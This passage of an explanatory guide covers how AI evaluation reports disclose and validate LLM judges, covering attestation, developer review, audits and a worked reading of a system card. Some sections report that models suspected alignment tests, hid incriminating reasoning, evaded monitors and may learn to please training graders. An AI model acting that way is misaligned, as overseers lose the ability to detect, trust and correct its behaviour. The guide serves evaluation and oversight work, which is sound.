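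| Trade secrets | The name of an unreleased judge | That it is an unreleased model from the same developer, and how it was validated |

The hardest case is a judge that also works as a safeguard. Suppose a company uses the same model to grade its misuse tests and to block dangerous requests from customers. If the company published that the model misses 30% of harmful answers on one topic and 2% on the others, attackers would know which topic to try. The company could reasonably publish only an average and give the breakdown by topic to a government institute.

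Even the average might help an attacker a little. The same concern is a poor reason for a company to withhold the admission that "nobody has validated this model", even if the admission suggests that its safeguard is weak. Attackers can try the safeguard themselves and see what gets through, while customers and regulators usually rely on the report. If the admission really would create a serious danger, the company probably shouldn't rely on that safeguard yet.

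An outside laboratory might let evaluators use its model as a judge under a contract that forbids naming it. The evaluators can still describe it as "a commercial model from a company unconnected with the developer", but readers then can't look up how well it performs as a judge or repeat the grading. If the laboratory forbids even that description, the evaluators need another judge, because readers couldn't interpret the score.

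STREAM's sample text is a useful model for how to word a disclosure about withheld evidence. In it, a fictional developer says that it tested 12 further threat scenarios, that it can't describe them in detail because the information would be hazardous, and what it concluded from them. Readers then know that the evidence exists and how much of it they can't see.

### How an outside party can vouch for withheld details

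Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail. ISED describes three groups: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developers or owners of the system. An evaluator might publish the judge's error rates, show the questions to a government institute, and give the developer a full account of any weakness.

The public then has to trust that the private material supports the published claims. STREAM addresses this through attestation, a statement by an independent party that it has seen what the report leaves out. A report loses no points for omitting sensitive information if it states that the specific information was shared with such a party, and the party provides a relevant attestation.

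Suppose the invented report's tasks had concerned dangerous biology. An attestation from a government institute might read:

> On June 3, 2026, the evaluators gave us all 400 tasks, the rubrics, the model's outputs and every verdict by Larch 3. The public report describes this material accurately. Two of our biologists graded 50 randomly chosen outputs without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with Larch 3 on 41. We did not examine the other outputs or repeat the test. The developer did not pay us and could not change this statement.

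The 82% agreement rate gives readers some evidence of the judge's accuracy. The rest of the statement confirms only that the material exists and matches its description. Someone could truthfully attest to having seen 400 outputs from a judge that was wrong on half of them. Readers therefore need to know whether the outside party looked at the material, checked part of it or repeated the work.

Attestation also takes time, which evaluators in a hurry may not have. Few organisations have both the expertise and permission to handle dangerous material, and they can't review every test before every launch. When none is available, the evaluators can disclose that they withheld the details and that nobody outside has seen them. This disclosure would be accurate, though it would not earn the point under STREAM.

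Private access can sometimes give the public better evidence than a fully open test would. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning during evaluations. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, it found little sign of this in the answers, but the reasoning in 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. OpenAI reports that the figure in comparison samples was 0%. Readers can't inspect the reasoning, but Apollo's figures give them reason to be more cautious about the reassuring result.

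### When the developer must approve the report

Outside evaluators often sign non-disclosure agreements to test a model before its release, and some agreements give the developer a say over what the evaluators publish. METR, which has been unusually open about this, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the report. METR added that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result.

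Developers have legitimate reasons to see a draft. They can correct factual mistakes, notice dangerous details or remove confidential information that the evaluators needed for their work. METR used unpublished benchmark scores from OpenAI to reach its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI might not have shared them without some control over what was published.

A developer with the right to approve a report, not just comment on it, could refuse permission to publish, and readers would never know the report existed. If five groups tested a model, two found a serious problem, and the developer approved only the other three reports, all three might be accurate but together they would mislead readers about the model. METR's assurance about its own conclusions can't rule this out, because it covers only a published report.

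Such an assurance is still valuable, partly because readers would notice its absence. If METR had always stated that a developer's review did not change its conclusions, and then left that sentence out of one report, people would ask why. Readers can notice such an omission only if the evaluator publishes regularly and uses consistent wording.

A developer can also influence an evaluation before anyone drafts the report. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own agent software. This may well make the results more accurate, but it also means the developer helped choose the test conditions. Evaluators can naturally mention this when they disclose their relationship with the developer, as ISED requests.

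Evaluators have the most bargaining power before they agree to do the work. They can ask for a contract that limits the developer's review to factual errors and specific kinds of sensitive information, sets a deadline for comments, and lets them announce that they completed an evaluation even if they can't publish its findings. They can also ask for permanent permission to disclose how long they had, which version they tested, how they graded the outputs and which checks they didn't finish. Access dates might reveal a launch that is still secret, but that justifies withholding them only until the release.

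## Checking a finished report

Most readers cannot influence what evaluators disclose, so they have to judge a finished report by what it contains. Several research teams have measured how much reports usually disclose.

### What audits have found

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one card. No card met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what result would have changed the conclusion.

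The figure of 16 takes the best example of each criterion from any of the cards, so it overstates how well each developer did. OpenAI's card met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. Three criteria concern LLM judges, but their ratings are in a chart and supplementary files, and the paper mainly discusses other gaps. The total of 16 is therefore a poor guide to how well the cards described their judges.

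Two of the three researchers independently rated most of the tests, then all three met to settle differences and invited the companies to object. They disclose in a footnote that, "due to time constraints", only one person did the first rating of Google DeepMind's card, which scored lowest, although all three later reviewed it together. All three had helped write STREAM, and they chose cards that were more detailed than most.

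*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in one database. (The abstract counts 101,843 results and the main text 101,955.) Grouping the results by model, benchmark and measure gave 50,461 combinations, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the maximum answer length. Both settings belong to the tested model, so the 96.5% figure is not direct evidence about LLM judges.

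For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

Another headline result is that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled. This seems to depend largely on which benchmarks had descriptions in the database. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description that could fill most of the fields. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. A benchmark with a thorough paper could therefore score 11% because nobody had added its description to the database.

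The 96.5% also depends on which results are in the database. EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, the project's public website, reports a missing setting in 78% of 134,652 combinations. The difference probably comes from which results the database included, since reporting habits rarely change that fast.

This audit also used language models. An existing tool had used one to write the benchmark descriptions from papers and catalogues. Claude Haiku 4.5 then sorted all 635 benchmarks into subjects using only their names, and wrongly put JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges, under law. People inspected every label and changed 17. The software that matched different spellings of the same benchmark was less reliable and was right for 77.4% of a sample of 200 names. Reuel and colleagues disclose all of this. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues also used a language model for part of their counts of unvalidated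 judges, and published its prompts and their check on it.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scores each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in five areas: the versions of the benchmark and grader, the agent software, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the test.

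One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and the scoring is inconsistent. The paper for MBPP, a coding benchmark, got full credit for cost because it reported the computing used in training. The SWE-bench paper also reported training computing but got no credit because it left out the cost of running the test. Full credit would have doubled its total from 0.20 to 0.40. For two other papers, a web conversion failed and the auditor worked from the abstract and the code repository. A zero for either paper may mean only that the auditor hadn't read the part with the relevant detail.

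Reviews of particular fields have found that authors often leave out the exact model version. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 92% of papers named their language model but only 16% gave its exact version. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 20% reported the version and 40% shared their prompts. Thirteen used no experts to check the judge. *LLJ Cards* (2026) also describes missing versions, with some authors writing only "ChatGPT". These reviews cover research papers, so company reports may be better or worse.

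### Six steps for reading one report

Averages like these don't help much in judging a particular report. The steps below start with the report's claim because a reader who starts with the limitations section will find only the limitations the authors thought of.

1. Find the claim. Copy the exact sentence the authors want readers to believe, and the number behind it. In the invented report, the claim is that the model "succeeds at most tasks of this kind", and the number is 60%. If the summary and the results section word the claim differently, copy both. It also helps to write down the decision at stake. Bordes and colleagues separate evaluations for choosing between models from those for deciding whether a model is ready to deploy, and a score can be good enough for the first purpose and not the second.

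2. Find who or what scored it. Search the whole document, including the appendices, for "grader", "judge", "classifier", "monitor" and "rubric". If the authors refer to an earlier report for their methods, search that too. The invented report mentions a language model but doesn't name it.

3. Find the validation state. Decide whether people checked this judge on these outputs, on a subset, only in earlier work, or not at all, and whether the check covers the headline number. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) is a good example. Its judges make several small decisions about each response, and software combines them into a final label. The researchers had people check the final labels, because most of the small decisions could be right while the combination was wrong. Two language models also rated the responses, but the paper gives the agreement with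 people separately.

4. List the shortcuts. Compare the number of tasks in the benchmark with the number in the results, and look for the number of runs, the model version, the testing dates and any human review. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "silent subsetting" for results on part of a benchmark that authors present as results on all of it. The usual reason is cost. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running them all with an agent can cost thousands of dollars per model.

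5. Decide which way each shortcut pushes the score, and roughly how far. The size can be surprising. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, taking away a model's tools cut its score on a materials science benchmark from 74% to 38%. The direction isn't always predictable either. Changes to the prompt moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points in the same study, with opposite effects on different types of task. When the direction is unclear, write "either way".

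6. Restate the claim at the strength the evidence allows. For the invented report, that might be: "An unnamed language model passed 60% of the model's outputs on 400 tasks. The report gives no evidence of how often its verdicts were right."

The restated claim will often be dull, but a reader can compare it with the original to see which part lacks support.

### Bounding a score when the report is silent

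A reader who needs a number can assume limits for the judge's error rates and calculate the range of possible true scores. Suppose the judge in the invented report passes 80–100% of correct outputs and fails 70–100% of incorrect ones. By the correction formula, the true score is then between about 43% and 75%.

The low end comes from the most lenient judge within those limits, which passes every correct output and 30% of the wrong ones. With 171 correct outputs and 229 wrong ones, it would pass 171 + 69 = 240. The high end comes from the strictest judge, which passes 80% of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones. It would pass 240 only if 300 outputs were correct.

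The result depends heavily on the limits:

| Correct outputs the judge passes | Incorrect outputs the judge fails | True score behind a reported 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 90–100% | 56–67% |
| 80–100% | 70–100% | 43–75% |
| 70–100% | 50–100% | 20–86% |

These ranges apply to the 400 tasks in the test. For a claim about "tasks of this kind", the middle range widens to roughly 36–81%, because chance also affected which tasks the team included.

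Readers who don't know what limits to assume can instead work out how lenient the judge would have to be for the claim to fail. If the raw score is 60% and the judge does better than chance, the true score is above 50% as long as the judge's specificity is less than 20 points below its sensitivity. For example, a judge that passes 90% of correct outputs has to fail more than 70% of incorrect ones. Many judges might not do that. With a raw score of 75%, the gap could be anything under 50 points, so the same claim would be much safer.

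The limits should come from published checks of judges on similar work, preferably of the same judge. Even an agreement rate gives a simple range. The judges in *SciIntBench* each disagreed with people on roughly 9% of responses, so their scores couldn't differ from people's by more than about nine points. If a judge like that gave a score of 60%, people's score would be between about 51% and 69%.

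Borrowing that figure for the invented report would be risky, though, because checking responses for research integrity is a different job from grading open-ended tasks. The judges agreed with people least on the prompts the researchers call covert. Claude Opus 4.7's 91.5% agreement rate also leaves out 24 responses for which it gave no valid verdict. Counting those as disagreements would lower the rate to about 89%.

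Published checks probably also overstate how accurate judges usually are, because a team that finds its judge is poor has good reason to replace it before publishing. A cautious reader therefore uses the worst relevant result. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large gave Gemma 72% on law questions when the true score was 33%. The judge must have passed at least 58% of the wrong answers, so its specificity was at most 42%. If the judge in the invented report were that lenient, a reported score of 60% could correspond to a true score of about 5%.

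Anyone who publishes a range like this should state the assumed limits and their source next to it. If nobody has checked a judge on anything similar, it is better to give the break-even point without the range.

### Reading part of the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) includes a safety test called Production Benchmarks, made up of conversations that represent challenging examples from real use of OpenAI's products.

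The card states the safety claim more strongly in the summary than in the results section. In the summary, OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and writes that it responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. In the results section, OpenAI writes that Astra "performed on par with or better than" Sol across all the safety evaluations.

The score is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which OpenAI's policies don't disallow the model's response or actions. The section mentions "graders" only to warn that they change over time, which makes scores from older cards hard to compare. It doesn't specify whether the graders are people, programs or language models, though language models are by far the most likely because the test consists of open-ended conversations. It also gives no error rates for the graders and mentions no comparison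 with people. A reader should search the rest of the card and the earlier cards that introduced the test before recording these as gaps in OpenAI's reporting.

Some of the test's design choices bias the result in a known direction. OpenAI ran it without the product's additional safeguards, so the released product may be safer than the scores suggest. OpenAI states this clearly and also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

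The choice of conversations may favour Astra. OpenAI built the test around cases where its "existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". Suppose two equally safe models each mishandle a random 10% of conversations. A test made up entirely of the first model's failures would give it 0% and the second model about 90%. OpenAI makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests, calling older models' lower scores "expected". Sol is at a disadvantage in Production Benchmarks if it was one of the existing models, but OpenAI doesn't say in that section whether it was.

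Training could have a similar effect. The summary attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning", the stage of training that rewards a model for good responses. If the graders used in training resemble those in the test, Astra may have learned to give responses that they score highly, including some that don't deserve it. A reader would need to know how the two sets of graders differ.

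A restated claim might read, "On a set of hard conversations, OpenAI's graders rated Astra's responses acceptable about as often as Sol's, or more often. We don't know how accurate the graders are, or how much the choice of conversations contributed." This is still some evidence that Astra is safer than Sol, because a grader that treats both models alike will usually rank them correctly. It is much weaker evidence for any absolute rate of safe behaviour.

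The summary also reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result needs even more care, because the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitoring detects it. If the monitoring caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often.

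Detection rates could plausibly differ between Astra and Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect in ordinary work could be small. Readers need a detection rate for each model to interpret the flags.

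The date someone read the card matters too. On September 22, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because of a misconfiguration. The change log entry doesn't include the old and new figures. Anyone who quoted the first version would have to find a saved copy to see how far off the original scores were.

### What silence justifies

A team may have done a check that its report doesn't mention. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that a paper with a score of 0.20 "may have been a careful piece of work" whose authors didn't write the details down.

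If a report doesn't mention checking its LLM judge, the chance that the team checked it anyway depends on how often teams report the checks they do. Suppose 50 teams out of 100 check their judge, and 40 of those mention it. Of the 60 teams that don't mention a check, 10 did one, or one in six. If only 20 of the 50 mention it, 30 of the 80 teams that don't mention a check did one, which is more than a third. Nobody knows the real proportions, because an audit of published papers can count only the checks that teams report.

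Silence is more telling when the same report describes checks on other judges, since the authors evidently thought such checks were worth reporting.

If a report doesn't say whether the team checked its LLM judge, readers have to treat the score as if the judge were unchecked. Even if the team did check it, the judge may have done badly and the team may have preferred not to publish that.

If a report doesn't state whether anyone checked the judge, readers should say so rather than claim that nobody did, which is an accusation and may be false. The simplest way to find out is to ask the team, as Reed and colleagues did when they sent each company its ratings before finalising them. A customer or journalist could ask who compared the judge's verdicts with people's, on how many outputs, and with what result. If the team answers privately, it is worth asking them to add the answer to the report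 so that other readers can rely on it too.

### When audits reward form over substance

Most audits check whether information is present, which is easier than judging its quality. Reuel and colleagues admit that an accurate entry can pass their checks even when it omits something more important. Their database also includes records in a format that calls for "unknown" when contributors don't know the version of the testing software, so a filled field may contain no information.

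They worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as evidence of a good evaluation. To make this harder, they give no grades or pass marks. That probably helps, but a company can still claim in a press release that its report is "93% complete".

Adding the scores into a total makes the problem worse, because points for minor details can outweigh a missing validation. STREAM gives full credit for explaining why no validation was done. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi weight all their areas equally to avoid arguing over which matters most, but publish each area's score so that readers can choose their own weights.

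Auditors could require validation of the LLM judge instead of counting it as one point toward a report's score. They would then mark a report with no validation result as supporting only a claim about what the judge passed, however many other items the report included.

An auditor who only reads documents also can't tell whether they are true. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers, but they didn't rerun any tests, so they could have noticed only errors visible in the papers or code repositories. Where evaluators have published the outputs, an auditor can regrade a few. If a quarter of the invented report's 240 passes were wrong, a specialist who regraded 20 of them at random could expect to find about five errors and would have less than a 1% chance of finding none.
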